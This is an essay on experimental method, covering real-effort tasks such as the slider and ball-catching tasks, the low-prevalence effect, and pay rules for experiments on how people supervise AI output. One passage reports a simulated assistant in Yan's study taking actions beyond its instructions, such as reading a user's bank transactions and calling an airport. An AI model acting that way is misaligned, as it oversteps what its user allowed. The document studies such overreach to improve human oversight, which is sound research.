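How much more participants produce when paid more depends on how steeply their cost of effort rises. Suppose the effort cost of producing the *y*th unit is *k y*^γ, where *k* is a constant and γ sets how fast the cost rises. The participant stops when this cost reaches the pay per unit, *w*, so *y* = (*w*/*k*)^(1/γ). If the pay is sixteen times higher, output is sixteen times higher when γ is 1, twice as high when γ is 4, and less than 5% higher when γ is 62.

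Satisfaction from the task can also make effort less responsive to pay. If each unit gives the participant pleasure worth 5 cents, raising the pay sixteenfold, from half a cent to 8 cents, only slightly more than doubles the total reward per unit, from 5.5 cents to 13.

### The dispute over the slider task

The slider task shows 48 sliders on a screen, all set to 0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants have two minutes to drag as many as they can to exactly 50. Gill and Prowse argued for it mainly because it gives a finely graded score quickly enough for the same person to repeat it many times. With ten observations per person, a researcher can separate lasting differences between people from changes in their effort.

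In the original experiment, 120 people in Oxford played ten rounds of a contest. Each round paired a first mover with a second mover, who saw the first mover's score before starting. They competed for a prize drawn at random between 10 pence and £3.90. With equal scores, each had a 50% chance of winning, and each additional slider raised a player's chance by one percentage point. A slider was therefore worth between 0.1 and 3.9 pence on average, depending on the prize. The scores of the 60 first movers are simpler to interpret because they had no rival's score to react to. They completed about 0.7 more sliders for each extra £1 of prize. Average output rose from about 22 sliders at the smallest prizes to about 26 at the largest.

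Dozens of studies adopted the slider task, on subjects from tax compliance to volunteering. But several found that treatments expected to change people's motivation had little or no effect on how many sliders they completed. Araujo and colleagues tested whether pay affected that number at all. They dropped the contest and paid each participant a fixed rate per slider for ten rounds, with a different rate for each of three groups.

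| Pay per slider | Participants | Average hourly pay | Sliders per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cents | 42 | $3.92 | 26.1 |
| 2 cents | 43 | $15.95 | 26.6 |
| 8 cents | 63 | $65.46 | 27.3 |

The lowest rate came to about half the US federal minimum wage and the highest to slightly more than an average lawyer's hourly pay. Yet output rose by less than 5%. Adjusted for learning, the gain from the lowest rate to the highest was 1.05 sliders (standard error 0.65), which is not clearly different from zero.

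The gain is also small compared with the differences in participants' underlying ability, which had a standard deviation of about 3.5 sliders, more than three times the effect of pay. If ability follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person on 8 cents would be faster than a randomly chosen person on half a cent about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if pay had no effect. Practice added more than four sliders over the session. Three-quarters of the participants said afterwards that they would have done just as much at any lower rate.

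An effect this small is hard to detect. Araujo and colleagues resampled their data and estimated that an experiment would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of even the sixteenfold difference in pay. With 200 people per group, the chance of detecting the effect of raising pay from half a cent to 2 cents would be only 37%. The researchers therefore suspect that many earlier null results were false negatives. A new management style or payment scheme might have changed how motivated people felt without changing the number of sliders they completed by a detectable amount.

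It is less clear why output was so flat. In the simple cost model above, these averages require a γ of about 62, which means that placing 1% more sliders would make the next one about 85% more costly. Ordinary tiredness is unlikely to increase that fast over two minutes. More plausibly, people were close to the limit of how quickly they could move a mouse accurately, or they were working for something other than the money. The researchers' own experience suggests both. All ten did the task unpaid, found themselves trying to beat their personal best, and were frustrated that more effort did not help.

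When Araujo and colleagues reanalysed the Oxford data, the same rise in the value of a slider predicted a gain of 3.3 sliders, three times their own estimate from Pittsburgh. Removing six first movers with unusually low scores reduced the gain to 2.7, which was still significantly larger. One possible reason is that Oxford participants saw the prize change from round to round and may have thought their effort should change too. The contest may also have mattered, because placing a slider reduced the opponent's chance of winning, and two players who did nothing would still have had equal chances at the prize. Some people may therefore have held back when the prize was small. The experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them can't separate these explanations.

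*Measuring Costly Effort Using the Slider Task* (Gill and Prowse, 2018) makes a fuller case for the task, although it does not cite the Pittsburgh experiment. It reanalyses the same 60 first movers to show what repeated observations add. Using all ten rounds and adjusting for each person's usual output, the paper estimated that each extra £1 of prize raised output by 0.67 sliders (standard error 0.16). Using one randomly chosen round per person, the estimate was almost the same, but the standard error was 0.83, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. The adjustment matters because 65% of the variation in output came from lasting differences between people.

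This is a good argument for measuring the same people repeatedly, but it doesn't address the Pittsburgh result. Repetition makes an estimate more precise without showing whether people responded to the pay rate itself or to seeing it change. A researcher who plans to pay separate groups different rates also can't rely on an effect found by changing the rate for the same people.

Gill and Prowse's other claim, that the data reveal each person's effort cost, is weaker. They assume that the effort cost of placing *e* sliders is *ce*²/2, where *c* differs from person to person. If the prize is *v*, the best choice is *v*/(100*c*) sliders, so output should be proportional to the prize. By their estimates, someone with a fairly low effort cost places about 26 sliders for a £2 prize. The formula then implies about one slider for a 10 pence prize and 51 for £3.90, but the screen has only 48. Actual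 output was far from proportional to the prize, so the estimates of *c* mostly reflect how many sliders a person usually places and are a poor guide to how that person responds to pay.

On this evidence, the slider task is a poor choice for comparing groups on different pay when participants have nothing else to do. It may still be useful for tracking changes within individuals, if the design can rule out that participants are responding to what they think the researcher expects.

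### Giving participants something else to do

In Pittsburgh, participants who stopped moving sliders could only sit and look at them. Dutcher, Salmon and Saral (2020), in *Is “Real” Effort More Real?*, argue that this explains the result better than any feature of the slider task. In the standard economic model of labour, people divide a fixed amount of time between work and other activities, and they work when the pay is worth more to them than the best alternative. If the alternative is worth nothing, half a cent per slider is enough to make them work the whole time, and a higher rate can't make them work longer. Dutcher et al. note that experiments with spelling and encoding tasks had also found no effect of pay.

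In *Monetary and non-monetary incentives in real-effort tournaments*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2018) found that people worked hard in two-player contests even when there was no money to win. Non-monetary motives had less influence when participants could leave the laboratory early, press a button for a paid break, or work on a different paid activity. In a further experiment with a paid alternative, Erkal and colleagues found that effort rose with pay. Brice Corgnet and colleagues had earlier found that participants responded more strongly to pay when they could browse the internet, and Eckartz had found the same when they had paid alternatives. Both results held across more than one kind of task.

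When participants have nothing else to do, a researcher can also mistake boredom for dedication. In some experiments, people kept working after they had done enough to earn their payment, and the researchers attributed this to intrinsic motivation or a moral commitment to work. When Engel ran a similar experiment in 2010 with another activity available, participants generally switched to it once they had done enough to be paid.

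The choice of alternative to working matters because the researcher needs to know what it is worth to participants. Browsing the internet is realistic, but thirty seconds of it on an unfamiliar computer may have little appeal, and its value differs from person to person. Most people want to be able to leave early, but offering this means the experiment has to last long enough for leaving to matter, sometimes up to an hour. Participants in online studies can usually do this already, since finishing quickly frees them for other paid work, but the researcher doesn't know how much that work would pay.

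A paid alternative has a known value, but if it pays a constant rate per minute, effort on the task can still fail to respond to pay. Suppose someone places twelve sliders a minute and the alternative pays 10 cents a minute. At 1 cent per slider, the task earns 12 cents a minute, so this person should spend all their time on it. They should do the same at 4 cents per slider, so the researcher would again see no effect of pay.

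Dutcher and colleagues avoided this by making each additional second of slider work more expensive than the last. Their 48 participants had three minutes per round and could switch once from the sliders to a screen with noughts and crosses and word searches. Participants who spent the whole round there earned $1.19, however well they played. Time on the sliders reduced that sum, and the screen showed how much the next five seconds would cost. Someone who placed a slider every five seconds would earn the most by switching after 40 seconds if each slider paid 1 cent, or after 110 seconds if it paid 4 cents.

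The higher rate now made a large difference. Participants paid at the 4-cent rate placed about nine more sliders per round than those at the 1-cent rate, after adjusting for their speed in an opening round without the alternative. In Pittsburgh, a much larger increase in pay had added only one slider. The adjustment matters in a sample this small because the better-paid group in the new experiment happened to be faster to begin with, at 26 sliders against 22.

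But these participants responded mainly by working longer, averaging 86 seconds per round on the sliders at the higher rate and 50 at the lower one. Time spent predicted output almost perfectly. The experiment shows that people divide their time sensibly between two paid activities, but it doesn't show whether higher pay makes them concentrate harder while they work on a task. Dutcher and colleagues think that concentrating is a negligible burden in short tasks like this one, since half a cent was enough to get people in Pittsburgh working at full speed. That seems reasonable for dragging sliders but less convincing for a long afternoon of reading, when people can stay at the desk and stop paying attention.

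### Putting a price on each move

Gächter, Huang and Sefton (2015), in *Combining “real effort” with induced effort costs*, charged participants for their effort. In their ball-catching task, up to 52 balls fall down the screen in a minute, and the participant clicks to move a tray left or right to catch them. Each ball caught earns *P* tokens, and each click costs *C*. Clicking takes so little effort that the researchers could treat the charge as almost the whole effort cost, as in a stated-effort task, while participants still performed a real task.

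If *e* is the number of clicks and *f(e)* the number of balls caught, the participant earns *P f(e)* − *C e*. The best number of clicks satisfies *f′(e)* = *C*/*P*, so it depends only on the ratio of price to reward. The researchers estimated *f* from the data as roughly

*f(e)* = 10.1 + 5.5√*e* − 0.003*e*².

Balls sometimes fall onto the tray without a click, and each additional click adds fewer catches than the one before. If a click costs half as much as a ball earns, people earn the most by clicking until one more click would catch half a ball on average, which happens at about 19.5 clicks. The 64 participants each played thirty paid rounds, five under each combination of reward per ball and cost per click.

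| Reward per ball | Price per click | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 34.5 | 30.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

When clicks were free, doubling the reward made no significant difference, as the slider results would suggest. When the same participants did the same task but each click cost 5 tokens, doubling the reward raised the average from 18.6 to 30.9.

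Gächter and colleagues also used the design to look for motives other than money. Suppose catching a ball gave people pleasure worth 10 tokens. With a reward of 10 and a price of 5, they would act as if the ratio of price to reward were 5 to 20. Doubling the reward and the price would change that ratio to 10 to 30, so people should click less. But the number of clicks hardly changed (18.6 and 18.4), which suggests that enjoyment and mental strain had little influence compared with the money.

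The close match between predicted and actual clicks is slightly less impressive because the researchers estimated the relation between clicks and catches from the same experiment. But predicting each session's clicks from the other session's data gave essentially the same results. In two of the six conditions, the average number of clicks differed from the prediction by a small but statistically significant amount.

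The task also worked less well online than in the laboratory. When the researchers ran it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs, 74 of 95 recruits finished. They responded to prices and rewards in the expected directions, but their behaviour was noisier, and the relation between clicks and catches was too unstable to support exact predictions. Differences in screens, mice, connections and distractions probably all contributed. Anyone who wants exact predictions from an online sample needs to calibrate the task on similar participants first.

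Researchers can put a price on effort only when software can count the action. They could charge a supervisor for each source opened, but not for reading it carefully.

### Whether real and stated effort give the same results

Gary Charness, Uri Gneezy and Austin Henderson reviewed stated-effort and real-effort tasks in 2018. They thought the main advantage of stated effort was that experimenters can control its cost, which is particularly useful for testing theories, and that real effort came closer to the psychology of working. Gill and Prowse similarly argue that motives from outside the laboratory are more likely to carry over when people do actual work. Dutcher and colleagues looked for evidence that real effort makes the results more realistic and found none. They point out that most comparisons between the two kinds of task had changed both the cost and the form of effort.

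In 2009, Bortolotti, Devetag and Ortmann had groups count coins and paid everyone according to the worst performance in their group. The groups coordinated well. In the usual stated-effort version of this game, cooperation tends to collapse, because any effort above the group's minimum costs money and earns nothing. The coin counters had little else to do, so they lost almost nothing by working harder than the group's minimum. That could explain their success even if real work doesn't make people better at coordinating. In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had found that 96% of people in the stated-effort game chose the highest effort level when doing so was free.

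Dutcher and colleagues tested this explanation with groups of four who counted zeros. Each member earned 20 cents for every count contributed by the member who contributed least. In one version, participants could only work for the team, and they contributed an average of 14.2 counts per round. In the other, they could also keep counts for themselves at 10 cents each. Contributions there averaged only 5.5, but total output was about the same at 13.8, so people worked about as hard and moved their effort to where it paid reliably. Coordinating also brought a larger gain in the first version, which may account for some of the difference. But contributions in the second version fell over time, as one would expect if people were reacting to wasted effort.

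They then compared real and stated effort directly in a public goods game, in which people divide tokens between themselves and their group. Each token paid 20 cents to a participant who kept it, or 10 cents to each of the four group members if it went to the group. Everyone had ten tokens per round, which some participants earned by working and others received without work. Behaviour did not differ between the two versions.

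This is good evidence that doing real work does not by itself change how people share money. But the experiment fixed everyone's output at ten tokens to make the comparison fair, which removed the differences in speed and skill that make real work hard to predict. Dutcher and colleagues warn against concluding that the two methods always give the same results. They also knew of no study that had tested whether choices in real-effort tasks match people's behaviour at work any better than choices from a table of prices do.

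## Choosing and testing a supervision task

Most of economists' criteria for real-effort tasks also apply to supervision tasks. Effort should respond to pay, guessing shouldn't earn much, participants should have something else worth doing, and cases should be about equally hard. Equal difficulty is harder to achieve with AI errors than with standard tasks such as positioning sliders. Dissanayake and colleagues wrote a silent defect for each of their six Python tasks, and the share of participants who found and fixed it ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Researchers therefore need to randomize which supervisor sees which error, or differences in the errors' difficulty will look like differences between supervisors.

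A supervision task should require skill, because the ability to recognize a mistake is part of what an oversight experiment measures. Economists avoid skilled tasks because skill obscures the effect of pay. In the same study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough, since only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Researchers should recruit people with the skills the real job requires and measure those skills beforehand.

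Supervision adds two requirements. The researcher needs a reliable ground truth, which is available automatically when the task is counting zeros but not when someone has to decide whether an agent exceeded its instructions. The AI must also make believable mistakes, similar to those of a real system.

### Five kinds of task

The simplest task is labeling distorted photographs with an AI's advice, which Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) used in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study of bonuses. At the other extreme, people approve or block an agent's actions one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this arrangement with two others that prompt the user less often. Three tasks from studies already described fall between these extremes.

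| Task | Ground truth | Expertise needed | Time per case | Realism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling distorted images | Certain, from the original photo | None | About 10 seconds | Low | Holstein and colleagues |
| Fact-checking sentences | Good, from careful raters | Skill at searching | 2–3 minutes | High | Jain and colleagues |
| Judging answers to specialist questions | Good, from an answer key | Little, by design | Minutes | Moderate | Recchia and colleagues |
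| Reviewing code | Good for known defects | Programming | 6–11 minutes | High | Dissanayake and colleagues |
| Approving an agent's actions | Often disputable | None for everyday tasks | About 8 seconds | High in form, low in stakes | Yan |

Distorted images are a cheap way to compare payment rules, but how well someone recognizes a blurred bird is weak evidence of whether they would notice a false medical claim. Specialist questions suit research on AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, though participants may have little choice but to defer to the AI. Code review resembles a job many people now do, but the cases are long, so each person can review only a few.

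Approving actions is fast and topical, but it is the hardest of the five to score. Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and an airport trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's goals and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. But 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan classed as excessive. They may not have noticed that nobody asked for the call, but it seems more likely that they thought it was helpful. Leaving out that action raises the blocking rate to 67.6%. Participants received a flat $10, so they had no financial reason to apply Yan's standard instead of their own.

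*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three studies of people checking a computer-using agent, describes a related difficulty: users' criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked. Researchers studying agents should therefore give supervisors explicit rules, such as a spending limit or a list of files the agent may open, and score only clear violations.

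Fact-checking single sentences is probably the best choice for a first experiment on error detection. The outputs are real, participants can check them with a search engine, and each case is short enough for one person to do dozens. Jain and colleagues chose sentences over whole responses because reliable labels were easier to collect.

### Natural and planted errors

Natural errors are mistakes that the AI made by itself. They are realistic by definition, but the researcher has to find them before the experiment, and a good AI makes few. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the researcher has to check about 1,250 outputs to find 25 errors. Errors that the researcher plants take much less work, and the researcher can choose their number and type, but they may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

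*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), a study of breast-cancer screening, offers a good way to combine the two. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists. Half showed cancers that later tests had confirmed or that were visible in hindsight, and half showed no cancer. Each case had an invented name and a plausible record, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing that a case had been inserted.

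A researcher can do the same with an AI by collecting several thousand of its outputs, identifying the real mistakes, and showing supervisors a sample in which mistakes are more common than usual. The correct outputs in the sample should match the mistakes in topic and difficulty. Otherwise supervisors can score well by flagging anything that looks hard.

In experiments on debate, researchers often instead tell an AI to argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. Recchia and colleagues note that this provides as much data on wrong answers as on right ones. However, an AI may defend an answer it was told to give less convincingly than one it arrived at itself, particularly if its training rewarded truthfulness. The method also makes deferring to the AI a poor strategy, whereas Recchia and colleagues wanted to know what people do with an AI that is usually right. They therefore used the model's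 own answers.

Planted errors should include omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about as well on omissions as on false statements. The errors should also be believable. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people's ratings of an AI depended on how many misses it made and whether they were plausible. One absurd mistake could therefore change how closely supervisors examine everything else.

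### The error rate and the low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

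Low prevalence affects experts too. The radiologists in the screening study missed 30% of the inserted cancers during normal work, when about 1% of patients had cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but radiologists would presumably take more care with what they believe are real patients, which should lead them to miss fewer cancers in the clinic.

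Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (a higher *c* in signal detection theory; *g* = −1.80), but their sensitivity (*d′*) did not reliably change (*g* = 0.13). The estimated shift in *c* is probably too large, since smaller studies reported larger shifts.

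Some of this caution is sensible, because the best threshold also rises when errors are rare, unless missing one is far worse than a false alarm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that higher rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, although prevalence had a stronger effect than reward.

Attention may also lapse. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) observed 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They concluded in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. This fits poorly with the meta-analysis, because mind wandering should usually reduce sensitivity too. The cause affects which remedy will work, because higher pay for catching errors can correct a threshold more easily than it can keep someone alert for three hours.

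The closest evidence on AI supervision comes from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it identified as targets. The more accurate the boxes were overall, the more often participants accepted a box around the wrong letter. Adding supervisors may not help. In a data-labelling study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed more than half the targets when targets made up only 10% of items, so pooling more judgements did not reduce the misses.

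An experiment in which a quarter of the outputs are wrong will therefore probably overstate how well people would supervise an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. The best solution is to show separate groups the same errors at two rates, say 25% and 2%. The drawback is the time this takes, because a supervisor must review 500 cases to see ten errors at the lower rate. That would take about 20 hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, or just over one hour at the pace of Yan's participants. A shorter design gives each supervisor 50 cases with one error and averages over many people. It measures the group's detection rate but provides almost no information about any individual's.

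Planting errors also raises the error rate, which can change how well people detect errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained the letter, raising the overall rate to 25%. Students then found more of the letters in the original displays. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays had contained that target.

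Airports use a similar system to train and monitor screeners, projecting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. In an oversight experiment, planting many fake citations may make supervisors better at catching them but no better at catching faulty arithmetic. How often each type of error appears matters, as well as the overall error rate. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

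### What supervisors know about the error rate

The low-prevalence effect depends on people knowing, or learning, that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift in threshold when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. Cox (2026) tested this in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. When targets fell from 80% to 20% of displays, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often, while the 98 who received none did not, but raised more false alarms. When targets are rare, feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect no target. Without feedback, they may suspect that they are overlooking something.

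Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found the same role for feedback when novices and medical professionals looked for signs of leukaemia in images of blood cells. They also cite earlier experiments in which telling people that targets were rare produced the effect without feedback.

The experiment should resemble the real job as closely as possible. Most people who supervise an AI know that it is usually right and seldom learn which errors they missed. A researcher who wants to predict their performance should give participants the approximate error rate and withhold feedback until the end. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This is realistic, but one person may take it to mean 60% and another 95%, so it helps to ask participants to estimate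 the AI's accuracy before and after the task. The wording should also be the same for everyone, because it can affect the results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

Researchers should assign different error rates to different people, because habits carry over from one block of trials to the next. In the blood-cell study, novices who began with feedback stayed cautious in the next block, which had no feedback, even though half the cells at the start of that block were abnormal. *How one block of trials influences the next* found similar carry-over in a large online study of skin lesions.

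Feedback between blocks may also affect how many errors people catch. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone saw their results, so practice could also explain the increase. An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but the difference is a good reason to randomize the order of cases and record what came before each error.

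### Time limits and the order of advice

A time limit forces supervisors to choose which cases to check, and Holstein and colleagues imposed a five-minute limit for this reason. But a supervisor who ran out of time then looks the same in the data as one who couldn't see the error. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself, but a six-minute limit would have interrupted many of the successful reviews. Unless the real job has a deadline, it is better to set no limit per case and let people leave when they finish, so that checking more means leaving later.

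Measuring reliance requires supervisors to answer before they see the AI's answer, but answering first also changes their behaviour. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce overreliance, so a study that uses this method may overstate how well people supervise when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.

Order also matters when people see other information alongside the AI's output. *First Impressions* (2026) showed participants customer reviews and an AI summary, varied which came first, and asked about their attitudes and whether they would buy. The AI summary influenced them more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. People in an oversight experiment may therefore defer more to the AI if they see its answer before the sources rather than after.

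In most jobs, people review the AI's work without first doing the task themselves. Programmers, for example, don't write their own version of a program to judge an agent's. The main group should therefore normally see the AI's output immediately, while a separate group answers the same questions alone to provide a baseline. To measure how the AI swayed each person, a researcher can have a third group answer before and after seeing its output. Comparing this group's final answers with the main group's will show how much answering first changed the result.

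### A pilot with pass marks

A pilot can reveal most problems with a task before they spoil the main experiment. The thresholds a task must meet in the pilot are rules of thumb, and a researcher should write them down before collecting any data.

| Check | How to run it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reach the ground truth | Three experts judge every case separately, with ample time and no answer key | Each agrees with the key on at least 95% of cases |
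| Supervisors alone score between chance and ceiling | About 30 people answer without the AI | An average of 60–90% on two-option questions |
| Accepting everything earns visibly less than checking | Compare careful checkers' earnings with those from accepting or rejecting everything | The gap exceeds the value of the extra time, and 80% of participants know which strategy pays more |
| More time or pay changes behaviour | Add one group with double pay and another with generous time | Checking time, sources opened or detection clearly rises in at least one group |
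| Planted errors look natural | Reviewers see known errors, half of them planted, and guess which are which | No more than 55% right in 400 guesses |

If experts disagree with the key, either the key is wrong or the case has no clear answer. If they agree with each other on a different answer, the key needs correcting. Disagreement among experts can be common even in technical fields. Three specialists had classified the 748 blood-cell images that Lyu and colleagues used, and all three agreed on only 547. Lyu and colleagues kept the disputed images because they had few to spare, but a researcher scoring supervisors should drop such cases, rewrite them or split them into smaller claims.

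If people score near chance without the AI, they have no basis for disagreeing with it, so the experiment would mostly measure deference. Researchers can fix this by providing sources, recruiting more skilled people or training participants. Lyu and colleagues' novices had to get 16 of their last 20 practice images right before they could continue. If unaided scores are near 100%, the questions are too easy to separate good supervisors from poor ones. The average can hide both problems, so each question needs checking too. One analysis in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) kept only the 42 questions that between 10% and 90% of people had answered correctly alone. Studies of scalable oversight are an exception because they often use questions that participants can't answer alone. In those studies, the pass mark should apply to supervisors'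 scores after they have examined the AI's answer with every source and tool available.

The earnings check identifies payment rules that reward laziness. Suppose 10 of 40 answers are wrong and each correct verdict pays 20 pence. Participants who accept everything earn £6.00. Careful checkers who catch eight errors and reject one correct answer earn £7.40, but take 40 minutes longer. If they value their time at £9 an hour, they give up £6.00 worth of time to earn an extra £1.40, so checking isn't worthwhile.

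Adding 60 pence for each caught error raises the checkers' earnings to £12.20. But someone who rejects everything now earns £8.00 without reading anything, and the checkers' lead of £4.20 is still too small. If each false alarm also costs 10 pence, checkers earn £12.10, accepting everything earns £6.00 and rejecting everything earns £5.00, so the rule passes. Shorter cases or a higher error rate would also help. If checking is financially worthwhile but participants don't realize it, the instructions need a worked example.

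If higher pay changes neither checking time nor detection, the task may have the same problem as the slider task. The researcher can then offer a paid alternative, let people leave early or widen the gap in pay. If checking time rises but detection doesn't, the supervisors probably lack the skill or the sources to find the errors, in which case more money won't help. A pilot is better at revealing changes in effort than in detection. With 25 people per group and detection rates that typically vary by 20 percentage points between people, it would miss a true ten-point improvement more than half the time.

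If reviewers can tell the planted errors from natural ones, the planted errors differ in some noticeable way, such as a change of tone, an unusually precise number or a mistake no current AI would make. Asking the reviewers what they noticed usually shows what to fix, but replacing the planted errors with real ones from the same AI is safer. Planted errors that look natural can still be easier to catch, so researchers should also compare detection rates for the two kinds. If supervisors catch 70% of the planted errors and 40% of the natural ones, the planted errors are too easy.

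Changing the task to pass one check can make it fail another. For example, extra sources may raise supervisors' accuracy above chance but double the time per case, so the bonus is no longer worth the effort of checking. The revised task therefore needs a second pilot with new participants, and the main results should exclude everyone from both pilots. Dissanayake and colleagues changed their interface and tasks after the first six participants and left those six out of the analysis.

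## Payment rules that reward honest and accurate judgements

Even a well-designed task can give misleading results if the payment rule rewards the wrong behaviour, and researchers seldom explain how they chose the rule. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies from late 2023 or earlier in which people recruited online made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 52 paid a bonus, usually for accuracy. Researchers mostly set the amounts by rule of thumb. A few tied base pay to the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's advice, but hardly any gave a reason for the size of the bonus. Only 12 studies discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and eight did not mention pay.

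Bonuses can be very small compared with base pay. *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a trip-planning study that Kaur and colleagues examine in detail, paid participants £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. They averaged £8.44 an hour, so the bonus seems to have added about 5%.

The review ends with a five-step framework. The researcher decides what the incentives are for, sets a fair base pay, designs the bonus, asks participants what they thought of the pay, and considers afterwards how the scheme may have affected the results. Designing the bonus means choosing the total amount, the type of bonus, the measure of performance and the formula that turns performance into money. Deciding the purpose first can rule out an accuracy bonus. For example, Kaur and colleagues examine another study that asked how much harm people saw in a machine's decisions about hate speech. Its researchers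 chose not to reward correct answers because accuracy wasn't their main goal, so Kaur and colleagues suggest a bonus for passing questions about the instructions instead.

The framework mostly advises researchers to use pilots to find out which payment formula works. But researchers can predict much of a formula's effect before running a pilot by asking what a participant who cared only about money would do.

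### What each rule rewards

Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 answers, each with a 25% chance of being wrong, and a check always reveals the truth. The table shows when the supervisor should reject an answer without checking it, and how much checking one answer adds to their expected earnings if they accept the other 19 unread. The earnings figures do not subtract the cost of the effort spent checking.

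| Payment rule | Reject an unchecked answer when | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|
| £5 flat fee | Pay gives no reason either way | Nothing |
| 25p per correct verdict | It is more likely wrong than right | 6.25p |
| £5 for at least 16 correct verdicts | It improves the chance of reaching 16 | About 25p |
| A prize for the highest score | It improves the chance of winning | Depends on rivals |
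| 20p per correct verdict, plus 60p per caught error, minus 10p per false alarm | The chance that it is wrong exceeds 27% | 20p |

A flat fee rewards participants for hurrying. If the fee is £5, someone who finishes in 20 minutes earns £15 an hour, while someone who takes 40 minutes earns £7.50. Paying by the hour removes this incentive but rewards people for leaving the page open while they do something else.

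If a supervisor earns *v* for each correct verdict and thinks an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, rejecting it earns *vp* on average and accepting it earns *v*(1 − *p*). The supervisor should therefore reject when *p* is above one half. Checking the answer secures the full *v*, so it adds *v* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time and *v* is 25 cents, a check is worth half a cent, which is one reason to consider separate bonuses for independent work.

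A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum for reaching a target. Checking an answer affects the payment only if the supervisor would otherwise finish one short. In the example, where the target is 16 correct verdicts, the chance that exactly 15 of the other 19 are correct is about 20%, which makes a check worth four times as much as at 25 pence per verdict. But if the target is 10 or 20, a check is worth less than a penny, because the supervisor is almost certain to reach 10 and very unlikely to reach 20. One study in the review paid $5 for accuracy above 65%. With the AI from the opening example, which gets 15 of 20 answers right, a supervisor could earn that bonus by accepting every answer.

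Tournaments reward supervisors for gambling. Suppose 15 of the 20 answers are right, a supervisor has no idea which ones, and the winner will probably need 16 correct verdicts. Accepting every answer gives a score of 15, which probably won't win. Rejecting one at random lowers the expected score to 14.5 but gives a 25% chance of reaching 16, so a supervisor who wants the prize should reject one. These random rejections look like false alarms in the data. One study in the review has the same weakness because it offered large bonuses to the two annotators who earned the most virtual money.

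Setting separate prices for misses and false alarms lets the researcher decide how suspicious supervisors should be. If a miss costs the supervisor *M* compared with catching the error, and a false alarm costs *A* compared with accepting the correct answer, rejecting is better when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*A*, or

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

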